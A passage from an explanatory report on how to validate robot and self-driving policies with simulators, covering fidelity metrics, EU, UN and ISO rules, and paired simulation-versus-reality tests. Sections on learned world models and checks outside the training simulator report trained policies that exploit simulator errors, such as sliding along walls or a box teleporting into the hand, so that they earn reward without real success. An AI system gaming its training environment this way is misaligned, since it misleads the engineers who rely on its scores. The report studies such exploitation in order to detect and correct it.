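E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0.

The inequality for the 20 policies also applies here, except that we maximise scores instead of minimising failure rates, and every possible policy is a candidate. On average, the best policy's training score overstates what any policy can achieve across all the simulators. The expected bias shrinks as n grows.

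Nobody can compute the bias directly, because that would require the best possible policy over infinitely many simulators. Muratore and colleagues estimate a related quantity, the optimality gap, which is how much worse a given policy scores than the best possible one:

1. Train a candidate policy on a set of randomly drawn simulators.
2. Draw several new sets. For each one, start from the candidate and continue training to get a reference policy.
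3. Run the candidate and the reference in each new simulator, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and subtract the candidate's score from the reference's.
4. If the candidate wins, use the result of a better reference policy if there is one. Otherwise, count the difference as zero.
5. Average the differences and compute an upper confidence bound on that average by resampling them many times. If the bound is above a chosen threshold, start again with more simulators.

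In the delivery-robot example, suppose the candidate fails 3 times in 10,000 crossings in the new simulators, and the reference policies, which trained on them, fail once. The gap of 0.0002 in failure rate suggests that the candidate is still tuned to the simulators it started with. This estimate tends to be too high because the reference policies are tuned to the new simulators. It can be too low if training fails to find good reference policies, a limitation that Muratore and colleagues acknowledge.

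The trained policies ran on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Policies trained in a single simulator solved both tasks in that simulator, but on the real machines they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. Most policies trained across randomized simulators worked on the machines, including policies from a rival method without the new estimator, so the results support randomized training more than they support the estimator.

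The estimator also assumes that reality resembles one of the randomized simulators. If robots slide along walls in all of them, the candidate and reference policies will all learn to slide, and the estimated gap can be close to zero. The estimator therefore detects a policy that is too specialised to some of the simulators, but not one that exploits an error they all share.

### Policies trained in learned world models

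Exploitation is harder to rule out when the simulator is a learned world model. In Habitat, an engineer could find the sliding rule and switch it off. A learned model has no explicit rules like this, and its errors can occur wherever its training data are sparse.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which the model generated a successful grasp that failed when carried out for real. The paper gives two reasons why such errors grow. First, the model builds each new image on images it generated earlier, so small mistakes accumulate. Second, as training changes the policy, it takes actions that were rare in the model's training data. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the model shows as success, so it steers the policy towards these errors.

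The errors also tend to favour the policy. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *PlayWorld* that models trained on human demonstrations, which mostly show successful attempts, often predicted success where the real robot failed. To correct this, they trained a model on 30 hours of data from a robot arm playing with objects unsupervised, including missed grasps and collisions. Across 18 policies, its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones.

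Those 18 policies had learned from human demonstrations and had never trained inside the world model. When Yin and colleagues trained policies inside it, real success rates improved by up to 65%. But if training went on too long, the score in the model kept rising while real success fell. They attribute this to small errors in depth or contact that shift the line between success and failure, so that the policy gradually adapts to those errors. We therefore can't infer much from the 0.88 correlation about policies at that stage.

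The same experiments also provide evidence that a policy can exploit errors in its training model and still work in reality. Several policies trained in the weaker, demonstration-based models learned actions that earned high rewards in the model but made no sense in reality, yet they often worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that the states in which these actions earn high rewards never arise in reality, so the useful part of the training still carries over. This is a hypothesis, and each policy had only 20 real trials. At a success rate near 50%, that gives a standard error of 11 percentage points, enough to hide a moderate drop in performance.

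One response to exploitation is to correct the model where it occurs. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, and the box then teleported into its grasp in the model. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot, recorded what happened and used the recordings to correct the model. Jiang and colleagues likewise collected 1,000 new attempts with the partly trained policy and updated their model on them.

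The method was tested in LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator that stood in for the real world. It raised a weak policy's success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method that trained its world model only once reached 50.9% and made no progress on the longest tasks. The new method updated its world model, but it also used a better model and started some practice runs midway through a task, so the updating accounts for an unknown part of the gain. Because the final test ran in LIBERO, errors in the world model couldn't inflate the score.

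*HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a separate model to score how unreliable each generated sequence is, and uses the score to limit the influence of unreliable sequences on training. This should help against errors the scoring model detects, but errors it misses would still earn full reward, and training would push the policy towards them. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, calls exploitation by a trained policy the most stringent test of a learned simulator. It recommends deliberately searching for exploits such as impossible contacts and loopholes in the reward.

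### Checks from outside the training simulator

The easiest check is to hold back some settings, such as street layouts or friction values, and test the policy only on those. This catches a policy that has memorised its training situations, but misses any simulator error that also affects the held-back settings. Kadian and colleagues' policies had never seen the test room, but testing there didn't reveal that they relied on sliding along walls, because the simulator applied the same collision rule in that room.

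An ensemble of simulators goes further by varying the physics. A policy that relies on a trick specific to one value of friction should fail in many of the other simulators, so a large spread in its results is a warning. But the simulators usually share the same equations and differ only in the numbers used in them. Muratore and colleagues found a larger gap between simulation and reality on the pole-balancing machine than on the ball-balancing one. They suspected the cause was friction and wear in a plastic gear, which their equations left out and which no choice of numbers could have added.

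A second simulator, built independently, can reveal errors in the first one's equations. If the delivery robot fails once in 10,000 crossings in one simulator and once in 500 in another, the company knows that at least one of them is wrong, though not which. The company would find the edging-out behaviour by running the policy in both and examining the crossings where the results differ. This works only if the second simulator models drivers differently, because two simulators that use the same traffic model may agree and both be wrong.

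Sliding shows how widely simulators can share an error. Kadian and colleagues report that it was on by default in two other simulators, MINOS and DeepMind Lab, and common in others, including Gibson and AI2-THOR. Developers had good reason to include it because it makes movement smoother for people playing games. A developer who checked a Habitat policy in one of these simulators could easily have seen it slide there too. Agreement between simulators is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent tests.

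Of these checks, only real trials don't depend on someone's model of the world. Their weakness is that there are few of them, but a few can be enough to expose a policy that grossly exploits the simulator, such as one that succeeds every time in simulation but only half the time on the robot. Finding a failure that occurs once in 1,000 crossings takes far more trials.

Researchers can learn more from the same number of trials by choosing them well. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, search for the conditions in which a four-legged robot and its simulator differ most. After each pair of runs, they use a statistical model to predict where the gap could be largest, and test those conditions next. The method assumes that the gap changes smoothly with the conditions. A trick like the teleporting box, which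 depends on the hand reaching a particular pose, may violate that assumption. The measured gap also applies only to the controller that the researchers tested, so a company that retrains its policy would have to repeat the search.

Developers often use real trials to guide training too. Yin and colleagues recommend stopping training when results on the real robot begin to fall. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) uses scores from the real robot to adjust the range of simulators in which the policy trains. Both approaches reduce exploitation of the simulator, but they make the real trials part of the selection. Suppose a developer saves 10 versions of a policy during training, each with a true success rate of 60%, and tries each one 20 times on the robot. The highest-scoring version will show a success rate of about 76% on average. To get an unbiased estimate,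 the developer has to test that version again in real trials that had no influence on training or on the choice.

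## Judging whether a simulator is credible for the claim

Because there are so few real trials, most evidence about rare failures still comes from the simulator. The developer therefore has to show that the simulator is credible, meaning there are documented reasons to trust it for one stated use.

The usual first step is to measure fidelity. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that researchers use "fidelity" and its near-synonyms inconsistently. The terms may refer to the accuracy of a sensor signal, the plausibility of a traffic scene or the chance that a policy will transfer to reality. Most measurements compare simulation with reality on individual data points, the policy's safety-relevant outputs or whole distributions of situations. A simulator can score well on any of these measurements and still predict failures wrongly.

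### Closeness of individual data points

Suppose the delivery-robot company photographs a real street and has the simulator render the same view. A simple metric is the mean absolute error,

(1/N) · Σ |rᵢ − sᵢ|,

where N is the number of pixels and rᵢ and sᵢ are the brightness of pixel i in the real and simulated images, on a scale from 0 to 255.

A simulated image can have a low average pixel error and still hide a failure that would happen in deployment. For example, a 1920 × 1080 image that is 5 levels too bright everywhere and otherwise perfect has an error of 5. A second image is perfect except in a patch of 40 × 90 pixels, where it clearly shows a distant cyclist whom a reflection on the real lens would hide. If each pixel in the patch is off by 100 levels, the error is 3,600 × 100 / 2,073,600, or about 0.17. The second image's error is nearly 30 times lower, yet the robot waits for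 the cyclist in simulation and pulls out in front of him on the street. Squaring the errors, as many metrics do, narrows the gap to 25 against 17, but the second image still has the lower error.

The decisive-feature approach compares only the parts of an image that determine the policy's decision:

1. Run the policy on a real image and a synthetic image of the same scene.
2. In each image, cover up different parts and record which ones change the decision. The decisive features are the smallest region that is enough to keep the decision the same.
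3. Compare the two regions, for example by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover.

Comparing which parts of the real and synthetic images the robot's decision depends on can reveal a problem even when the decisions agree. Suppose the robot waits for a cyclist in both images, but its decision depends on the bicycle's wheels in the real one and on a dark shadow on the ground in the synthetic one, because the simulator draws that shadow under every road user in any light. At dusk, when wheels are hard to see, the robot would still stop in simulation but might not stop on the street.

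The result depends on the technique used to find the decisive region, because different techniques can select different regions. It covers only the image pairs that the company compared, and it can't detect errors in how drivers behave. Still, it addresses a question that pixel errors leave open. Lambertenghi and colleagues show a real camera recording beside a comparable simulation that differs visibly in overall appearance, vehicle model, road markings and road users. They note that a separate investigation is needed to establish whether any of these differences affects the outcome of a test.

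### Closeness of safety-relevant outputs

Another option is to ignore the images and compare what the system does. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, suggests several metrics for this, including detection rates, positions and speeds over time, the moment braking begins, and time to collision. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed.

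These outputs are closer to the failure, but a small error can still change whether the robot passes or fails. Suppose the robot leaves the kerb when it detects no approaching car, and takes 4.7 seconds to clear the lane. It detects cars up to 40 metres away in simulation but only 38 metres away in reality, an error of about 5%. A car travelling at 30 km/h, just out of range when the robot sets off, arrives after 4.8 seconds in simulation, 0.1 seconds after the robot has cleared the lane. In reality, the car arrives after 4.56 seconds and hits the robot unless the driver slows down.

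An error of this size matters only when it exceeds the margin by which the robot passes, so a single tolerance for all tests will be too loose for the close calls or stricter than necessary for the rest. The average error over all crossings doesn't help either, because most crossings have no car near the critical distance. Zhao and colleagues propose a fidelity test that compares the failure rates themselves, but it needs enough failures to count in both simulation and the real world.

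### Closeness of whole distributions

A simulator may reproduce each situation well and still produce the wrong mixture of them. One way to measure this is the total variation distance,

d = ½ · Σ |P_real(k) − P_sim(k)|,

where P(k) is the share of crossings of kind k. It is 0 if the two mixtures are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In the earlier example, a parked van blocked the view in 1% of simulated crossings and 4% of real ones. The distance is only 0.03, but the real failure rate was two and a half times the simulated one.

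Even a distance of zero can mislead if engineers compare one feature at a time. Suppose that 10% of cars drive fast and 10% follow another car closely, both in the simulator and on the street, so each feature has a distance of zero. The simulator draws the two features independently, so 1% of its cars do both. On the street, half of the fast cars also follow closely, so 5% do both. If the robot fails in 0.5% of crossings with a car that does both, because the car in front hides it from the robot, these crossings contribute 0.00005 to the simulated failure rate and 0.00025 to the real one.

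Comparing the combinations would give a distance of 0.08 and expose the mismatch. But ten features with three levels each have 59,049 combinations, far more than 500 real crossings could cover. Image metrics have a similar weakness. The widely used Fréchet inception distance passes two sets of images through a neural network and compares the averages and spreads of the features the network extracts, so a few dangerous images hardly affect the score.

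### Validating the parts and the whole

Most simulators consist of separate models, which engineers usually validate one by one. They can check a sensor model by placing objects at known distances and comparing real and simulated detections. They can check a model of the vehicle's dynamics by giving a real and a simulated vehicle the same braking and steering commands and comparing the motion. They can check a traffic model by comparing simulated speeds, gaps and yielding with recordings of real traffic.

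Small errors in a simulator's parts can add up. Suppose the company accepts timing errors of up to 0.15 seconds in each part. The simulated camera detects cars 0.1 seconds too early, the simulated motor responds 0.1 seconds too soon, and simulated drivers brake 0.1 seconds too soon. Every part passes, but together the errors give the robot an extra 0.3 seconds in simulation, so a crossing it completes there with 0.2 seconds to spare would fail on the street.

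Other errors appear only when the parts work together. When a robot brakes hard, its body tips forward and the camera points at the ground. A camera test on a stationary robot won't show this, and neither will a braking test that ignores the camera. If a closed-loop simulation leaves this effect out, the error also carries over into every later step.

Testing only the whole system has the opposite weakness, because errors can cancel. Suppose the simulated camera sees 2 metres too far and the simulated motor starts 0.24 seconds too late. A car at 30 km/h travels 2 metres in 0.24 seconds, so the errors cancel and the simulation matches reality. A car at 15 km/h takes 0.48 seconds, so the simulator gives the robot 0.24 seconds more than it would really have. A whole-system test that used only cars at 30 km/h would find neither error. The company needs to test the parts to learn why the whole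 system matches reality, as well as testing the whole system to find errors that tests of the parts miss.

Engineers can also replace some simulated parts with real ones. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, for example, the vehicle's actual computer receives simulated sensor data, and in vehicle-in-the-loop testing a real vehicle drives among virtual traffic. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend recording separately whether the scenario, other road users, perception, localization, actuation and control hardware are real or simulated, because the names of the methods don't make this clear. They don't assume that more physical parts give stronger evidence. A scale-model car has real sensors and motors, but its results may not transfer to a full-size car.

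Only 61 of the 235 studies in the review (26%) report metrics from more than one of four families: sensors and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Even covering several families does not establish which discrepancies between simulation and reality cause wrong verdicts.

### The EU regulation

The EU regulation has been in force since September 2022. It covers type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle design before the manufacturer may put it on the market. It applies only to fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or in automated valet parking. A March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, added detailed requirements for valet parking but did not change the rules on simulation.

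For simulation, a manufacturer has to do five main things:

1. Describe the simulator's purpose, assumptions and known limitations.
2. Check the code and estimate its numerical errors.
3. Vary the inputs to find which parameters affect the results most, and calibrate those carefully.
4. Choose metrics and validation scenarios, and show that the simulator agrees with real data closely enough.
5. Estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, parameters and model structure, carry it through to the results, and add safety margins where it is large.

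In the fourth step, the manufacturer sets a numerical tolerance and has to justify that it is acceptable for the purpose of the test. The regulation accepts validation of subsystems, combinations of subsystems, the integrated system, or more than one of these. The approval authority assesses the documentation and may choose to run physical tests of the complete toolchain.

The validation scenarios must be sufficient to show that the simulator will perform the same way in other scenarios. No finite list of scenarios can establish this, so the manufacturer has to rely on an engineering argument.

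A simulator could meet all of this and still give an inaccurate failure rate. The regulation covers cars, buses and lorries, not the delivery robot, but the company could follow the same method. Suppose the company requires the simulated stopping position to be within 0.3 metres of the real one in 95% of validation tests, and the simulator passes. Up to 5% of crossings could still be outside that tolerance. If 5% are outside it and one in 50 of those is a false safe, the discrepancy is 0.05/50 = 0.001, ten times the simulated failure rate.

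The EU doesn't accept simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, such as keeping in lane for at least five minutes and avoiding a pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h. The list includes 14 collision-avoidance tests. These tests check basic competence, but like the Tesla's ten passes at Mcity, they can't show that the failure rate is low.

The regulation contains one well-known number, 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation. According to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre guidance for manufacturers and authorities, this is only an example of a possible criterion, and manufacturers define their own criteria, which may be qualitative. The guidance is voluntary, including its long appendix on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

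Nobody could verify a rate of one death per 10 million hours before approval. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. The EU's small-series scheme, which still limits most driverless vehicles, allows 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove ten hours every day, they would need about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours.

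After approval, the manufacturer must notify the authorities without delay of any critical occurrence, meaning a collision with the system engaged that causes an injury needing medical assistance, damage above a threshold or an airbag deployment. It has a month to report other serious problems that need fixing, such as driving outside the operational design domain. Each year it must also report occurrences per hour or kilometre and show that they are consistent with the safety performance assessed before the vehicle went on the market. This annual report is the closest the regulation comes to comparing a prediction with the real failure rate, but the regulation does not define how large a difference counts as an inconsistency.

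### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems. The two sets have closely aligned technical requirements but take effect differently.

UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force, belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's type approvals. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* estimated that it would take effect in about a month.

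Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. According to *ADS* (2026), a record from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), 12 parties voted on 24 June 2026 to establish the regulation. It imposes no duties on manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law.

Both rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that at a meeting in March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts depend more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley also notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the global regulation sets no single performance metric.

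The virtual tools have to meet credibility criteria, and a June amendment recorded by UNECE requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For the delivery robot, the document might list snow, or streets where drivers rarely give way, as outside the simulator's scope. Anyone checking a claim could then see which crossings the million simulated runs cannot represent.

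It is less clear how far assessors may rely on simulation. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of the UN regulation from April, would allow assessors to run confirmatory tests virtually if the tests are within the toolchain's scope and capability. If an assessor used the manufacturer's own simulator, any modelling error in the manufacturer's evidence would also affect the confirmatory tests. The EU regulation avoids this by requiring physical tests that simulation cannot replace.

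UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) is due to be considered for adoption in March 2027. Experts who met in May to discuss virtual testing for vehicle rules in general had not yet agreed on uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels, according to UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). Agreed values for these would turn a judgement about credibility into a limit on the discrepancy between simulation and reality.

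Under both sets of UN rules, manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting on their vehicles after deployment.

### The ISO specification

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published a method for judging the simulator itself, ISO/PAS 34506:2026. It is voluntary. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, from November 2026, describes it as the first international qualification scheme for virtual test environments. It has three levels:

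- Performance concerns how well the simulation environment works. For the delivery robot, this would include comparing its simulated and real stopping distances.
- Development process concerns how the simulation environment was built. The company might need records of which data it used for calibration and what changed between versions.
- Usage concerns how people apply the simulation environment. A simulator validated on dry streets could pass the first two levels and still be the wrong tool for a claim about icy ones.

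The usage level matters most for a failure rate, because credibility depends on the claim. The specification can support the evidence for approval under UN Regulation No. 185, but it doesn't replace that regulation's requirements. Highways News mentions no maximum discrepancy. The specification may also need updating for newer simulators, since Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to it, said it hoped to see the specification extended to the latest simulation methods.

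### Whether approval licenses a failure rate

| Rule | Status | What the developer supplies about the simulator | Duty after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since September 2022 | Documentation, and validation against a tolerance that the manufacturer sets and justifies | Immediate, one-month and yearly reports |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | End of January 2027 at the earliest | Evidence of credibility, as part of a safety case | Monitoring and reporting |
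| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Established June 2026; binding only through national law | Evidence of credibility, as part of a safety case | Monitoring and reporting |
| ISO/PAS 34506:2026 | Published, voluntary | Evidence on performance, development process and usage | None, because it covers only the simulator |

A tolerance on stopping distance or detection range applies to only one output of the simulator. None of the three sets of legal rules limits the difference between simulated and real failure rates. If a manufacturer includes a failure rate in its safety case and an authority approves the vehicle, the authority has accepted the argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Approval doesn't mean that anyone has shown the real rate is below the stated number, so a company that cites it as evidence for that number is claiming more than the authority decided.

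### The case for credibility assessment

The EU regulation sets no universal tolerance because it covers many kinds of simulator, from a model of a single brake to a complete virtual city, and a tolerance that suits one could be meaningless for another. Its credibility framework is therefore general and concentrates effort on the tools whose errors could do the most harm. The framework aims to define the limits within which a simulator may support the assessment. Documenting those limits should also keep other teams from using the simulator outside them or misreading its results.

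Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, who co-led the ISO work, argues that more confidence in simulation could make safety validation more efficient and support safe deployment. Before the specification, there was no internationally agreed way to judge whether a simulator was trustworthy, and each authority had to work this out for itself. Even without a threshold, an assessor who knows which data was used for calibration can tell whether it was used again for validation, as happened with the crash statistics used to tune TeraSim's drivers.

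These are good reasons to require the assessment. They support using a simulator to find faults, compare versions and choose physical tests, and they make a claimed failure rate easier to examine. But they don't supply the missing limit on the discrepancy between simulation and reality, because a well-documented simulator can still be wrong about how often drivers fail to slow down.

### Eriksson's criticism

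Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, a legal analysis of the EU regulation, argues that type approval never resolves the uncertainty about how automated vehicles will behave. Algorithms can already be opaque, he argues, and interactions in an open physical environment add a further opacity, because no one can fully inspect the resulting behaviour in a laboratory. He says regulators respond in three ways: they limit vehicles to an operational design domain, test overall behaviour in scenarios instead of examining how components work, and move much of the testing to public roads and to surveillance after sale. In his view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects of an experiment that never ends.

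The text of the regulation supports much of this. The manufacturer sets the tolerance and the acceptance criteria, few physical tests are required, and the yearly reports are meant to show whether the earlier assessment was right. The arithmetic also supports it, since no affordable test programme could confirm 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour before the vehicles are in use. Even organisations that welcome the UN rules see approval as provisional. The international motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, called them the beginning of an evolving framework and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

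The criticism is less decisive about what should follow. If the uncertainty can't be removed before deployment, the alternatives are to keep the vehicles off the road or to introduce them gradually and measure what happens. Only monitoring in service provides evidence of the failure rate in actual use, so its inclusion in the rules is a strength. The stronger objection concerns how much exposure the public accepts while the evidence accumulates, and who decides when to stop.

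The small-series limit of 1,500 registrations a year has kept that exposure low. The 2026 amendment begins to lift the limit with valet parking, where the vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h. This is a sensible place to start because crashes at such speeds are usually less severe. For faster vehicles, gradual expansion would protect the public only if the yearly reports could show that the original assessment was wrong. Suppose a manufacturer predicted one serious collision per million kilometres, and its fleet had 12 in four million. The prediction implies about four, so an authority could see at once that something was wrong. If the safety case made only a qualitative argument, the manufacturer might report the same 12 collisions as consistent with it.

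## Running the same tests in simulation and in reality

To measure how often a simulator gets the outcome of a test wrong, a developer can run the same tests in the simulator and on the real machine and count how often the results differ. Neither the regulations nor the ISO method includes this comparison, but researchers have made it with cars on test tracks, with scale models and with robot arms.

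### Building a paired test

A paired test keeps the policy and the situation the same in both runs. For the delivery robot in the invented example, the company could build one as follows:

1. Record a real crossing, including the positions and speeds of everyone nearby, the light, the road surface and the moment when the robot set off.
2. Rebuild that crossing in the simulator.
3. Run the same version of the policy from the same starting point and apply the same definition of failure.
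4. Write down both outcomes.

The company can also recreate a simulated crossing on a closed track. This is the safer way to check simulated failures because dummies can replace people.

Even a perfect simulator would not match reality every time, since the same situation can end differently on different attempts. If the robot fails at a particular crossing half the time, a perfect simulator will match the real outcome in only half of the paired runs. Repeating some of the real runs shows how much disagreement to expect.

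### The two conditional rates

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, ran paired tests of a robot arm on a precise grasping task. They scanned the real scene with a phone and rebuilt it in a simulator. One policy gave these results in 60 pairs:

| | Passed in simulation | Failed in simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed in reality | 29 | 12 | 41 |
| Failed in reality | 7 | 12 | 19 |
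| Total | 36 | 24 | 60 |

The simplest summary is agreement, the share of pairs with the same outcome, which is 41/60, or 68%. But two unrelated sets of outcomes with these pass rates would agree about 54% of the time. Agreement also gives the 7 false safes the same weight as the 12 false alarms.

Two conditional rates keep them apart. The confirmation rate, c, is the share of simulated failures that also fail in reality, here 12/24 or 50%. The false-safe rate, f, is the share of simulated passes that fail in reality, here 7/36 or 19%. Every real failure belongs to a pair that either failed or passed in simulation, so

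p_real = p_sim · c + (1 − p_sim) · f.

For this policy, that is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.194 = 0.317, which matches the 19 real failures in 60 runs. The table also gives the discrepancy as the share of false safes minus the share of false alarms, which is 7/60 − 12/60, or −8.3 percentage points.

A second policy in the same experiment also had 24 simulated failures and seven false safes, but only eight false alarms. Its real failure rate was 38%, against 32% for the other policy, although both failed equally often in simulation. The standard error of the difference in real failure rates is about 9 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

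### The identity applied to the delivery robot

Suppose the company rebuilds all 500 of its real crossings in the simulator and the robot passes every one. Since it also passed every one in reality, the two sets of results agree 100% of the time. A simulator that always reported a pass would also agree 100% of the time.

The 500 pairs contain no false safes, so the 95% upper confidence bound on f is about 0.006. They contain no simulated failures either, so they provide no information about c. The company can assume the worst, c = 1, and take the simulated failure rate of 0.0001 as exact:

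p_real ≤ 0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.006 ≈ 0.0061.

False safes account for about 98% of this bound. Even if every simulated failure turned out to be a false alarm, the bound would fall only to 0.0060. Restaging the 100 simulated failures on a track would help the engineers find faults, but it would hardly change the bound on the real failure rate.

Pairing has not improved the bound, since the 500 real crossings alone gave 0.006. To show a rate below 0.001 this way, the company would need about 3,300 crossings that passed in both simulation and reality. That is slightly more than the 3,000 it would need without a simulator, because 0.0001 of the 0.001 is reserved for the simulated failures.

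In the identity, p_sim is the failure rate in simulated copies of real situations. It equals the failure rate from the million simulated crossings only if situations also occur as often in the simulator as in reality. The simulator gets some frequencies wrong, such as that of parked vans, but this barely matters here because the false-safe term is much larger.

### From a simulated intersection to a test track

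In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) started with simulation. They built a detailed virtual copy of a test site in Concord, California, and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crossed, stopped for a moment and walked on. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they paused. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, and 2% of the 1,294 runs were unsafe.

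They then picked seven of these cases by hand and ran them 23 times on the real site, with a Lincoln car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. In simulation, two of the cases were unsafe, three were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two were comfortably safe. Five of the eight runs of the unsafe cases were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. One of the 15 runs of the safe cases was unsafe, a near miss of 1.94 metres where the simulator had predicted 5.85.

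Putting these figures into the identity gives a real failure rate of about 8%, four times the simulated one, but this is not a usable estimate. More than four-fifths of it comes from that single near miss. Ten of the 15 runs used cases chosen because they were close to failing, and these probably fail more often than a typical simulated pass. The comfortably safe cases had no failures in five runs, but with so few runs the 95% upper confidence bound on their failure rate is 45%.

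Real outcomes varied between repeated runs of the same test. In one of the two unsafe cases, the closest distance ranged from 2.06 to 6.19 metres across four runs, only two of which were unsafe. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. The researchers therefore simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the timings that had actually occurred. The simulated paths still differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point, compared with about 1 to 4 between repeats of the same simulation. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator was good enough to find useful track tests, but not good enough for a guarantee made in simulation to apply to the real car.

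The experiment also shows how much labor paired tests take. Eight people took half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to complete about 25 runs. At that pace, 3,300 runs would take eight people 66 working days after the set-up.

### A model car and its digital twin

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, could do many more runs because their car was one-sixteenth of full size. It followed the middle of an 11-metre track, and a simulator reproduced the car, the camera and the track. Three neural network designs each drove 50 laps without leaving the road, both in simulation and on the real track. The researchers then distorted the camera images, for example with blur, noise or fog, at five levels of strength. This gave 285 pairs of one-lap runs.

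The simulated car failed in 69% of these runs and the real one in 72%. Of the 86 simulated passes that the researchers followed up, 25 failed on the real track, a false-safe rate of 29%. The paper's totals imply that about nine in ten simulated failures also failed in reality, and that about 18 false alarms offset most of the false safes, which kept the two overall failure rates close.

The direction of the error depended on the kind of test. The researchers also ran 36 pairs with adversarial images, which are patterns computed to make a network steer the wrong way. The simulated car did worse in 16 of these pairs, and the real car did worse in none. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the natural variation in real images makes adversarial images less effective.

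The researchers trained separate networks of the same design for the simulator and the real car, so the two tests in each pair ran different policies. Some of the disagreement in the results may come from differences between the networks and not from the simulator.

The study also found a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat in reality. For each run, the researchers measured how uncertain the network was about its steering. Of the 42 simulated passes with above-median uncertainty, 21 failed on the real track, compared with four of the other 44. Uncertainty was the only one of the three signals they tried that worked, so the difference would probably be smaller on new data. Still, the delivery-robot company could use such a signal to choose the simulated passes most likely to be false safes for its few real tests.

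### Predicting real failures from simulated ones

In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested whether simulated results could predict the situations in which a real machine would fail. One machine was a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and they varied the block's starting position. The other was a small racing car that follows a winding path, and they varied the path's width and the car's speed. For each machine, they fitted one statistical predictor to simulated runs only and another to simulated runs plus a few real ones, 20 for the arm and 30 for the car. They then checked both predictors on 20 new, randomly chosen real runs.

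For runs that failed in reality, the paper reports that the simulation-only predictor was right 11% of the time for the arm and 36% for the car, compared with 89% and 100% when real runs were added. For runs that succeeded, the simulation-only predictor was right 91% and 100% of the time, and the one with real data 82% and 100%. The percentages imply nine real failures for the arm and 11 for the car. Over all 20 runs of each, the simulation-only predictor was right in 11 cases for the arm and 13 for the car, compared with 17 and 20 with real data.

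The simulation-only predictor did badly on failures because it predicted success for nearly every run. For the arm, it predicted that 18 of the 20 runs would succeed, but eight of those 18 failed. The simulator had left out the limits of the arm's reach. For the car, it predicted 16 successes, and seven of those predictions were wrong because the simulated car didn't slip sideways at high speed.

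| Tests | Real failures among simulated failures | Real failures among simulated passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues, full-size car | 5 of 8 (63%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| Stocco and colleagues, model car, distorted images | about 90% | 25 of 86 (29%) |
| Parashar and colleagues, robot arm (predicted outcomes) | 1 of 2 | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Parashar and colleagues, racing car (predicted outcomes) | 4 of 4 | 7 of 16 (44%) |
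| Xu and colleagues, first grasping policy | 12 of 24 (50%) | 7 of 36 (19%) |
| Xu and colleagues, second grasping policy | 16 of 24 (67%) | 7 of 36 (19%) |

All of these tests involved difficult situations or unreliable policies, so we can infer little about ordinary use from the false-safe rates in the last column. For comparison, the delivery robot needs a false-safe rate below 0.09% to meet its target of one failure in a thousand crossings.

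### Ranking policies

Most paired experiments in robotics don't report conditional rates. They give each policy a success rate in simulation and another in reality, and report how well the two line up across policies. Three measures are common:

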